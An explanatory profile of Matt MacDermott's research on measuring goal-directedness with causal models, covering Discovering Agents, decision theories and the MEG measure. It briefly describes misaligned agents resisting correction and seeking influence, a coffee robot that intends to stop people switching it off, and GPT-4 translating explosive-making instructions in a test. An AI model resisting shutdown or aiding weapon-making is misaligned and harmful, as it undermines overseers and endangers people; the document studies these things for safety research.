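# Matt MacDermott on causal accounts of agency and measuring goal-directedness

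## Who is Matt MacDermott, and why does he study goal-directedness?

Matt MacDermott is an AI safety researcher who works on the theory of agency. He studies how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a goal. He usually uses causal models, which are diagrams of which variables affect which others, with probabilities attached. Since January 2026 he has been an Associate Program Officer for technical AI safety at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

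MacDermott took a master's degree in mathematics at Bristol and then a doctorate in computer science at Imperial College London, where his page lists Francesco Belardinelli as his supervisor. He belonged to the Safe and Trusted AI doctoral training centre, for which he described his early project as being on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward without doing harm as it learns. In winter 2022 he joined SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment with experienced mentors. From 2024 he worked with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and in 2025 he was a research scientist at LawZero, the non-profit Bengio set up to develop AI without goals of its own.

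Much of his work on agency came out of the Causal Incentives Working Group, a collaboration founded in late 2020 by Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Tom Everitt of DeepMind, as FHI reported at the time. By July 2023 it had members at Imperial, Oxford, Google DeepMind, New York University and several other universities. MacDermott wrote papers with DeepMind staff but was not on the staff himself. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) listed him under Imperial, as did DeepMind's alignment team when it announced *Discovering Agents*, a paper on finding agents in causal models on which he was fifth of six authors.

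MacDermott wrote for the Future of Life Institute that he entered the field because AI could transform the world within a few decades, and whether the change is good or bad depends on the particulars of how the AI works. Among those particulars, he is interested in what goals are, where agents get them, and how agents act on them.

*Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, by Everitt, Hammond and colleagues (MacDermott was seventh of the eight authors), compares a misaligned agent with an asteroid. An asteroid has no intentions and will not resist being deflected, but an agent whose goal conflicts with human interests might. It might also seek influence, since more influence over the world helps with many different goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) argues for measurement on the basis of worries like these. Developers who want more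 useful systems tend to make them more agentic, while other researchers trace individual, systemic and catastrophic risks to that same property. Evaluators test for it, governance proposals depend on it, and a few prominent figures, including Bengio, would prefer systems without it. All of them need some way to tell how much a given system pursues a goal. The argument requires only that a large and distinctive share of AI harms come from goals, since a goalless tool can also do plenty of damage in the wrong hands.

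### A mouse and some cheese

MacDermott and his co-authors start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the view that we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. On this view, there is no further fact inside the system to discover. Making this precise requires a model of the system and its surroundings, and MacDermott and his co-authors introduce theirs with the example of a mouse.

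The mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese lies to the left or to the right, with equal probability. The mouse sees which, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or misses it. That gives three variables: S for the position of the cheese, D for the mouse's move, and T for whether it gets the cheese. S affects D, because the mouse looks before it moves, and S and D together settle T. Draw an arrow for each of these direct effects, give each variable a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows into it (its parents), and the result is a causal Bayesian network. The probability of any full course of events is then a product:

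P(s, d, t) = P(s) · P(d | s) · P(t | s, d)

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The probability that the cheese is on the left, the mouse goes left and the mouse gets it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

The network is causal because it also gives the right answers about interventions. An intervention, written do(D = left), sets a variable from outside. Here, someone picks the mouse up and puts it down on the left. To calculate the effect, we drop the factor P(d | s) from the product, fix D at "left" and keep everything else. Moving the mouse doesn't change where the cheese is, so the cheese is still on the left half the time and the mouse gets it with probability 0.5. If we only observe the mouse going left, the probability that it gets the cheese is 0.8, because the mouse usually goes to the side with the cheese and its move is therefore evidence of where the cheese is.

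A causal influence diagram adds a hypothesis by marking some variables as decisions and others as utilities. Here D, so far an ordinary variable, becomes a decision, and a utility function assigns +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. The diagram doesn't specify how the mouse decides. A policy does, by giving the probability of each move for each position of the cheese. Always approaching the cheese has an expected utility of 1, the 80% policy has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and moving at random has 0.

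The second diagram is optional. The first already describes the mouse completely, and the same relabelling would work on a falling stone. Under the intentional stance, the relabelling is justified if assuming the mouse is after the cheese predicts its moves better than chance. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure in the 2024 paper, quantifies how much better.

### Forum writing in 2023

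MacDermott had been writing about the question for some time on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked sites where AI safety researchers post informal work. In February 2023 he proposed splitting agent foundations, the conceptual and mathematical study of agency, into two branches that he thought were diverging.

The normative branch is about how to build an ideal agent in principle. Its main example is *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays that MacDermott summed up as a search for an embedded version of AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every possible model of the world, cannot run on any real computer, and is not part of the world it acts on. The normative branch also includes decision theory and logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The descriptive branch is about understanding the agents we actually encounter. His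 examples included John Wentworth's work on agent models, shard theory (an account of how goals form during training) and *Discovering Agents*.

He gave each branch its own theory of change, an account of how the research would make AI safer. At its most ambitious, descriptive work would let someone take the weights of a neural network, or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel, and work out its goals and its model of the world. One could then check whether an AI is aligned, and perhaps edit its goals. A less ambitious version would only guide how goals form in training. Normative work might clarify concepts, since the ideal agent may be easier to understand than any real one. Its more ambitious aim was to build an aligned AI by hand from well-understood parts, but MacDermott thought this had become less realistic because mainstream machine learning was moving too fast.

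He also set a list of descriptive subproblems beside the four in *Embedded Agency*.

| Problem for an ideal agent | Problem for someone modelling a real one |
|---|---|
| Decision theory: which kinds of consequence of an action should count? | Input and output channels: what in the world counts as an action or an observation? |
| Embedded world-models: how can an agent model a world that is bigger than it is? | Internal components: what do agents contain besides goals and world-models? |
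| Robust delegation: how can an agent keep its successors aligned with it? | Future agents: how far do goals pass down to later selves and successors? |
| Subsystem alignment: what if the agent's parts have their own agendas? | Subagents and superagents: when do several agents make up one? |
| None | Identifying agents: which parts of the world contain agents, and with what goals? |

Most of his own research belongs in the last row. A reader pointed him to a paper that treated understanding agents in general as a much stronger version of building one, because the builder has to understand only a single agent. MacDermott wasn't convinced. He replied that writing a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how some arbitrary program plays, which a person could attempt without knowing the rules.

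That summer the working group published a sequence of posts called *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. MacDermott co-wrote four of them and was the lead author of the one on agency, *Agency from a causal perspective*, written with Fox and three others. The post treats agency as goal-directedness and breaks it down into three features, using the example of a Mr Jones and his lawn sprinkler. Mr Jones has options, because he can water the lawn or not. He has influence, because watering makes the grass greener. He also adapts, because he would probably stop watering if someone replaced his lawn with grass that needs no water. The post treats this third feature as the most important because it shows that the consequences drive the behaviour.

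From there they arrive at eight dimensions along which systems can be more or less agentic. Four are aspects of adaptation (speed, effectiveness, robustness, and how easily the system takes on a new goal), and the others are freedom, influence, coherence over time and self-preservation. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is more coherent than any human but has far fewer options, and a satnav is somewhat goal-directed but does nothing to preserve itself. They suggest, as a possibility to explore rather than a finding, that if systems can be goal-directed without preserving themselves, designers might be able to keep most of the benefits of agents while avoiding much of the danger. One of their open questions is whether goal-directedness can be measured in language models and in humans.

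In November 2023, MacDermott discussed how the field should organise itself in a dialogue with Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* He argued that most accounts of how misaligned AI does harm involve agents pursuing goals we would rather they didn't, that existing formal theories of agency do little to help us understand or avoid this, and that better theories look achievable. He expected disagreement only over the last claim, and his support for it was fairly thin. He said that few people had tried and that nobody had gathered much evidence that it couldn't work. That justifies a modest bet more than it justifies confidence, and he wanted roughly that, with many people from different specialisms trying and a small fraction finding something fundamental.

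MacDermott's practical suggestion was a "Reverse MATS", in which junior alignment researchers would assist senior academics in fields such as information theory or complexity science, and the two would look for a connection together. The junior researcher would know the common mistakes, such as assuming that the training signal must be the goal the trained model ends up with. Ammann doubted that the pairing was crucial and thought it mattered more to give experts good contact with the problems. MacDermott largely agreed, and wondered whether agency was the right angle to pitch to them.

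### Measuring optimisation

Earlier the same year, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), he and Gietelink Oldenziel had tried to measure optimisation, a concept close to goal-directedness, and had mostly failed. They were following the example of Claude Shannon, who turned "information" from a vague word into a quantity by defining an outcome with probability p as carrying −log₂ p bits. They asked whether optimisation could have a unit too.

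They began with a proposal from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, finds the probability of doing at least as well as the actual outcome with no optimiser at work, and converts that probability to bits as Shannon did. If eight outcomes are equally likely, the second best scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. An action with uncertain results gets the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

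If the mouse's default is random movement, it scores 1 bit for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it, so a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time averages 0.8 bits. But a mouse that moves at random averages 0.5 bits, although it does nothing beyond the default. The measure also depends only on the order of the outcomes, whereas coming second should presumably count for more when it is nearly as good as coming first than when it is barely better than coming last.

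Adding utilities should fix that, but a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Scoring getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1 describes the same preferences as scoring them at 100 and 0, so a sound measure must give the same answer for both. The two authors tried measuring each utility from the worst possible outcome, but found that the result then depends on what that outcome is, even if it has no chance of happening. They say this can drive the score arbitrarily low, but their formula actually raises it: getting the cheese scores 0 bits at first, and close to 1 bit after an impossible catastrophe is added to the list of outcomes. The measure is flawed in either case, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

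Some readers disliked the whole approach. One objected that if the score depends on what an observer expected, an observer who knew everything would never see an optimiser. A reply in the same discussion gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, and is tidy with it, the score is 11 bits. That score comes from comparing the room with and without the robot, so learning how the robot works does not reduce it. The reply seems right, but it doesn't explain how to determine what would have happened without the robot.

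In August the pair returned with a formal treatment. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, list seven things a measure should do:

1. It varies continuously with its inputs.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.
4. It is zero when expected utility stays at its default level.
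5. It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
6. The score of a probabilistic mixture of two results is the matching weighted average of their scores (convex-linearity).
7. It is "interesting and not weird".

They then prove that any measure with the first six properties is just expected utility on a chosen scale, with its zero at the default. Condition 6 requires the measure to be an average of scores for single outcomes. Conditions 2 and 3 ensure that those scores don't depend on how the utilities were written down. Condition 5 makes the scores rank every gamble as the original utilities do, so by a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the scores match those utilities up to the choice of scale and zero. Condition 4 fixes the zero. For the 80% mouse, one such measure is (0.6 − 0) / (1 − (−1)) = 0.3, which is only the rise in its chance of cheese from 0.5 to 0.8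 and can be calculated without a new theory.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call this moderately strong evidence that the seven conditions conflict. It isn't a proof, because the seventh condition is a matter of taste and some cleverly chosen scale might still be interesting. They also report a suggestion from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who would drop condition 6. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the action did, with size given by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard gauge of how far apart two distributions are). The 80% mouse scores about 0.32 bits. The measure meets the first five conditions, but it gives no score for single outcomes and so has no counterpart to Shannon's information content.

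One commenter objected to conditions 4 and 5 instead. Robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may pay less than a menial job, but it is surely harder, so the commenter asked why it should count as less optimisation. The response was that difficulty is reasonable to measure, but that perhaps we only want to give credit for useful optimisation. The two sides wanted to measure different quantities, and the project gave no basis for deciding which was right.

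MacDermott and his coauthors partly conceded this when they stopped. Among other things, they worried that the analogy with Shannon had put form over substance, and that a search like this needs a clear use case to guide it. MacDermott's next attempt took its use case from Dennett's question of when a goal helps to predict behaviour. The 2024 measure keeps the rule that rescaling the utilities must change nothing, but it scores how predictable the mouse's moves become once we suppose that the mouse wants the cheese.

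## How can a causal graph show what is an agent and how it decides?

Anyone drawing a causal influence diagram has to decide which variables are decisions and which are utilities. A mistake here carries over into any safety analysis that uses the diagram. *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott co-wrote, describes experiments that could determine how to label the variables, so that the labels don't have to rest on the person's judgment. It came out in 2022, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2023.

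The experiments rest on defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would pick another price if its customers became more sensitive to price and it knew this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. An earlier formal definition, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, identified agents as systems whose behaviour has a shorter description if we assume an objective. Kenton and his co-authors object that this definition is based only on what a system actually does, so the rock might count as an agent. It also fails for very simple systems, since a choice between two actions is too short to compress.

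### From mouse to diagram

An ordinary causal graph has a variable for what the mouse does but none for the rule it follows. A mechanised causal graph gives each ordinary variable V a mechanism variable, written Ṽ, that sets how V responds to its parents. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the decision rule. Earlier work also used mechanism variables, but *Discovering Agents* uses the arrows between them to find agents.

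In the paper's version of the mouse example, the mouse again starts in the middle of three squares, but it can't see the cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side otherwise. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse learns of this, the two chances swap and the mouse starts going left. It would also switch if the cheese's odds stayed at their original value but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the side it didn't choose. The graph therefore has arrows into the mouse's decision rule from two other mechanisms, those for the cheese and the ice.

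The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change. If the same trial is run many times, an intervention on a mechanism applies to every trial, so the mouse can adjust. An intervention on an ordinary variable happens in a single trial, after the mouse has formed its habits, and doesn't change its decision rule. Earlier work on games with several agents assumed that either all or none of them know about an intervention before choosing their policies. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extended the theory to cases where only some of them know.

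The procedure for labelling the graph has four steps:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed by intervention, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, from W̃ to Ṽ, stop W from affecting anything further along and check whether Ṽ still responds to W̃. If it does, the system cares about W for its own sake.
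3. For the same arrow, stop V from affecting anything further along and check whether the response disappears. If it does, V was adapting because of its consequences.
4. Call an arrow that passes both tests terminal. Label V a decision and W a utility, and assign decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect to the same agent.

In the mouse's graph, getting the cheese affects nothing further along, so the arrow from the cheese mechanism passes step 2 automatically. It also passes step 3, because a mouse whose moves made no difference to its position would have no reason to respond to the odds. The move is therefore a decision and getting the cheese is a utility. The arrow from the ice fails step 2. The mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese, so it would stop adapting to the ice if its position had no effect on whether it got the cheese.

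The authors prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that agents respond optimally to every intervention. Agents must also never switch between equally good rules without a reason, and experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any way they like. Real animals and AI systems will meet these conditions only roughly. In DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) claimed more modestly that the results give extra assurance against modelling mistakes.

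One such mistake involved actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. A plausible but mistaken diagram shows the critic as the only agent, with accurate prediction as its goal. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's prediction to its goal, so the standard analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, which is plainly false. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had raised this case as a reason to doubt the whole method. The new procedure finds two agents, because the actor also adapts, so an analysis for a single agent doesn't apply. If we treat the pair as one agent instead, the analysis shows the expected incentive to influence the state and the reward.

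### Where the definition struggles

The definition has some surprising results. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, reinforcement learning counts as an agent while it trains a policy, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer adapts. The authors see this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, but it makes the definition less convenient for assessing a finished system. In their post on agency, MacDermott and colleagues treat the difference as one of timescale. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. They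 place language models near the flexible end of this range, because a prompt can teach them new things without retraining.

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes, and the procedure gives no method for choosing those variables. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the mouse's position becomes the utility. MacDermott and colleagues accept that agency is relative to the variables in the model. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

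The procedure also has trouble with systems that contain several agents. When a robot and the person it assists share one utility, the procedure merges them into a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose decision rule affects its payoff only through another agent's response. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study when a group counts as one agent. They worry that simple AI agents might accidentally form a collective with goals that none of them has alone. MacDermott raised his own objections to *Discovering Agents* when he turned to measuring goal-directedness.

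### Choosing an action or choosing a rule

A graph that separates an agent's decision from its decision rule can also show which of the two the agent thinks of itself as choosing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this distinction to compare decision theories, which are accounts of how a rational agent should choose.

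The theories lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. You can take one or both of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box ("one-box") rather than both ("two-box"). In the mechanised graph, your decision rule D̃ affects both your decision D and, through the predictor's mechanism, the prediction. The decision and the prediction determine your payoff U.

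Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence, and gives each action d the value

E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]

where Obs stands for whatever you observe before choosing. One-boxing is evidence that the predictor expected it, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so you one-box.

Causal decision theory counts only what your action brings about:

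E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

The intervention cuts the arrow from your decision rule to your decision, so your choice is no longer evidence about the prediction. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, so you two-box.

Functional decision theory has you choose how every instance of your decision procedure behaves. MacDermott and his co-authors express it as an intervention on the rule:

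E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

The rule affects the prediction as well as the decision, so you one-box. The formula also leaves out your observations, which makes no difference here but matters a lot if you can see into both boxes.

In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that you would one-box on seeing the million. Once you see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about what the box holds, so under both evidential and causal theory you should take both boxes. The predictor can anticipate this, so an agent that would two-box finds the million only when the predictor errs, and expects $11,000, as in the original problem. An agent that would one-box on seeing the million, and take the $1,000 if the million is missing, expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Agents following either theory would therefore bind themselves to one-box if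 they had the chance beforehand.

An updateless agent acts as it would have committed itself to act, even if it never had the chance to commit. The graph shows that to do this, the agent has to both evaluate decision rules instead of actions and stop conditioning on what it sees. If it evaluates rules but still conditions on the box being full, it treats the box as full under every rule, so two-boxing still looks better.

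*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares leaving a visible $1,000 behind, which can seem perverse, to a case with the same structure. You are dying in the desert, and a driver whose predictions are 99% accurate will take you to the city only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 once you arrive. Many people think you should pay, even though you are already safe by then. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions are a poor guide when they differ between cases with the same structure.

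The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows another difference. You and a copy of you that runs the same source code each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for you whatever your twin does, but you both do better if you both cooperate than if you both defect. Under a physical notion of causation, an intervention on your decision rule doesn't change your twin's rule, because neither rule causes the other. Under a logical notion, the intervention changes what the code outputs wherever it runs, so your twin's rule changes too. Functional decision theory uses the logical notion, so it recommends cooperating.

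MacDermott and his co-authors classify decision theories in two ways. A theory is evidential, causal or functional, depending on whether it conditions, intervenes in a physical model or intervenes in a logical model. It is also updateful if it evaluates actions given the agent's observations, or updateless if it evaluates decision rules without using those observations. This gives six theories, including an updateful functional theory that they had not found in earlier literature.

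| Theory | Value of an option | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential (updateful) | E[U given D, Obs] | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Causal (updateful) | E[U given do(D), Obs], physical model | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateful functional | E[U given do(D), Obs], logical model | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | E[U given D̃] | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
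| Updateless causal | E[U given do(D̃)], physical model | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Functional (updateless) | E[U given do(D̃)], logical model | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

The graphs also repair a flaw in some versions of these puzzles. Suppose the predictor fills a transparent box if and only if it predicts that you will one-box, whatever you see. If you resolve to one-box exactly when the box is empty, you make every prediction false. In the graph, the decision and the prediction affect each other, which creates a loop. If the prediction depends on your decision rule instead, as in the version above, the loop disappears.

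### Can updateless evidential theory replace functional theory?

Each theory requires different knowledge. For evidential theory, you could watch similar agents face the same problem and record their actions and outcomes. For causal theory, you could run a randomised trial, assigning actions to such agents in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. For functional theory, you would need to know how the world would look if your decision procedure gave a different output everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would find that out.

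Updateless evidential theory avoids the problem, since it needs only the correlations between decision rules and outcomes. It matches functional theory in all three cases in the table. The two seem to differ only in cases that philosophers think may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion, where a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for harmless cigarettes. MacDermott and his co-authors conclude that updateless evidential theory is "probably an adequate substitute", both for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine learning systems.

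*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a blackmail case that shows how being updateless can change an agent's decision. An investor believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor who knows whether the scandal is real demands $100 million exactly when either there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or there is a scandal and the investor would refuse. An ordinary evidential agent that receives the demand pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. An updateless one compares a rule of paying with a rule of refusing before any demand arrives. Paying costs 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million on average, while refusing costs only $0.6 million, so it refuses.

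Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend functional theory, call the epistemic problem "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that mathematicians already reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be logically impossible. An agent needs only the narrower skill of recognizing when someone is predicting it and taking that into account, which ordinary people can often do. But they give no method for working out these logical dependencies from observation and experiment, and say this may be the largest open problem for their theory.

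A better reply is to criticize the substitute. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent certain to follow one rule gives every other rule probability zero. Probabilities conditional on those other rules are then undefined. Adding a little randomness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Taking that action is then evidence of damage, so the best action may look like the worst. They warn that the same difficulties may return when an agent conditions on a whole policy.

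The suggestion that an agent could learn from similar agents partly answers this, because some of those agents will have followed each rule. But the misleading correlations remain, since agents that follow an unusual rule may also differ in other ways that affect their payoff. Updateless evidential theory is therefore a good substitute when an agent has evidence about each rule that isn't distorted by such differences. The argument doesn't support a claim much stronger than "probably".

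### Which effects does an agent intend?

Even when we know that a system is an agent and what its options are, we may not know which effects of its choice it was aiming at. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and three others, AAMAS 2024) addresses this question with a definition of intention. Under this definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

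Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth $60,000 to him and the policy pays $100,000, so he gains $40,000 from the fire. If the insurer were certain to pay even without a fire, he would gain $100,000 by leaving the garage alone, so he wouldn't burn it down. He therefore intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

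The full definition covers actions with several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough by itself. The test therefore involves guaranteeing a set of outcomes together, and the set must be as small as possible. This requirement excludes the charity's newsletter, which she will also receive but which isn't one of her reasons for giving.

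The definition also covers instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. A robot sent to fetch coffee must first get beans, work the machine and stop people from switching it off. If any step were guaranteed, the robot could skip it, so it intends each one. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a path from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. Conversely, any graph with such a path has some version in which the agent does intend the outcome. Everitt and others had earlier proposed a formal test for instrumental goals that uses the same paths. In Bob's graph the car fails the test, because no arrow leads from it to anything he values.

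Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to read, the paper also gives a behavioural version, following *Discovering Agents*, in which an experimenter fixes an outcome and sees whether the system changes its policy. The two versions agree if the system responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

Ward and colleagues applied this to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right kept running to the end even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

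The researchers also tried the test on GPT-4, with one example conversation for each case. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical attention. In another conversation, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but continued if the user said "apple". When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first.

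The test worked less well in the last case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The authors suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence both fixed the outcome and changed how GPT-4 assessed the request, and the test can't separate these effects.

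## How does he measure goal-directedness, and does the measure work?

MacDermott's next paper on agency, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, was a spotlight poster at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It began from faults in his previous one, *Discovering Agents*, and he and his colleagues set out these criticisms in an appendix. The earlier paper's procedure requires someone to mark certain variables as mechanisms but gives no rule for choosing them. The mouse examples in the two papers have the same causal structure, yet the procedure finds an agent only in the version with mechanism variables. It also gives a yes-or-no verdict, although Dennett, whose work inspired it, treats agency as a matter of degree. The agent's utility has to be in the model from the start, whereas on Dennett's view the observer ascribes it. Finally, the procedure is theoretical and would be hard to run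 on a real system.

MEG needs only an ordinary causal Bayesian network and a guess about which variables are decisions and what goal they serve. It measures how well that guess predicts the decisions.

### From a goal to a score

To test whether the mouse is after the cheese, we need to predict what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. A clumsy mouse may want the cheese but not always go to it, so MacDermott and his co-authors make one prediction for each level of success the mouse could have.

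If the mouse scores +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, many policies have an expected utility of 0.6. The mouse could approach the cheese 80% of the time on either side, or always approach it on the left and do so only 60% of the time on the right. The second policy treats left and right differently, which the goal gives us no reason to expect. The measure uses the most random policy that reaches the given utility, meaning the one with the highest entropy, which here is the first. This choice assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success.

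Doing this for every attainable utility gives a family of model policies. For a single decision they all have the same form:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the model favours better actions. When β is zero, the model chooses actions at random, and as β grows, its choices approach perfect play.

We then find the family member that best predicts what the system really does, scoring it by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual move. Finally we subtract the score of a uniform guess. For a policy π and utility function U, with Π_U as the family of model policies:

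MEG_U(π) = max over π_m in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_m(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions D, Pa_D stands for what the system observes before each one, and |dom(D)| is the number of available actions.

For the 80% mouse, the best model predicts an approach to the cheese 80% of the time. That requires e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so β = log 2. The model's average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. A uniform guess scores log ½ = −0.69, so MEG = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always approaches the cheese has a MEG of 0.69.

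These numbers measure the evidence that the mouse is after the cheese rather than moving at random. Each run of the 80% mouse multiplies the odds that it is after the cheese by about e^0.19, or 1.2, and twenty runs multiply them by nearly fifty. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable but gets the cheese only half the time, as a random mouse would, so it scores 0 for goal-directedness towards the cheese.

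### What the authors prove

Multiplying the utilities by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. The scale of the utilities does matter if we put them directly into the standard formula from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behaviour. That formula comes from Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method and amounts to fixing β at 1. Doubling the utilities then improves the prediction for a perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, but worsens it for the 80% mouse from −0.53 to −0.82, below a coin toss. MEG avoids this because β can halve when the utilities double.

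Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −log 2. MacDermott and his coauthors argue that consistently terrible results are as unlikely to be an accident as excellent ones. Anyone who disagrees can give negative scores to policies that do worse than random.

The minimum MEG is zero, which a uniformly random policy scores. The maximum is the sum of log |dom(D)| over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. If several policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, so scores from problems of different sizes are hard to compare.

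A system also scores zero towards anything it can't affect. If no decision influences the utility, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random of them chooses uniformly among the available actions. The family then contains only the uniform guess, which is also the baseline, so the score is zero.

Often we don't know what the goal might be. We may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. MEG then takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, or over every function of some chosen target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try: liking cheese, disliking it and not caring. For a system that follows instructions, the target has to include the instruction, or obeying different instructions will look inconsistent.

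The authors also prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose that once we know some intermediate variables M, the decisions D tell us nothing more about the target T. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_M(D)

To prove it, take any utility function over T and give each value of M the average utility that follows from it:

U_M(m) = Σ_t P(T = t | M = m) · U_T(t)

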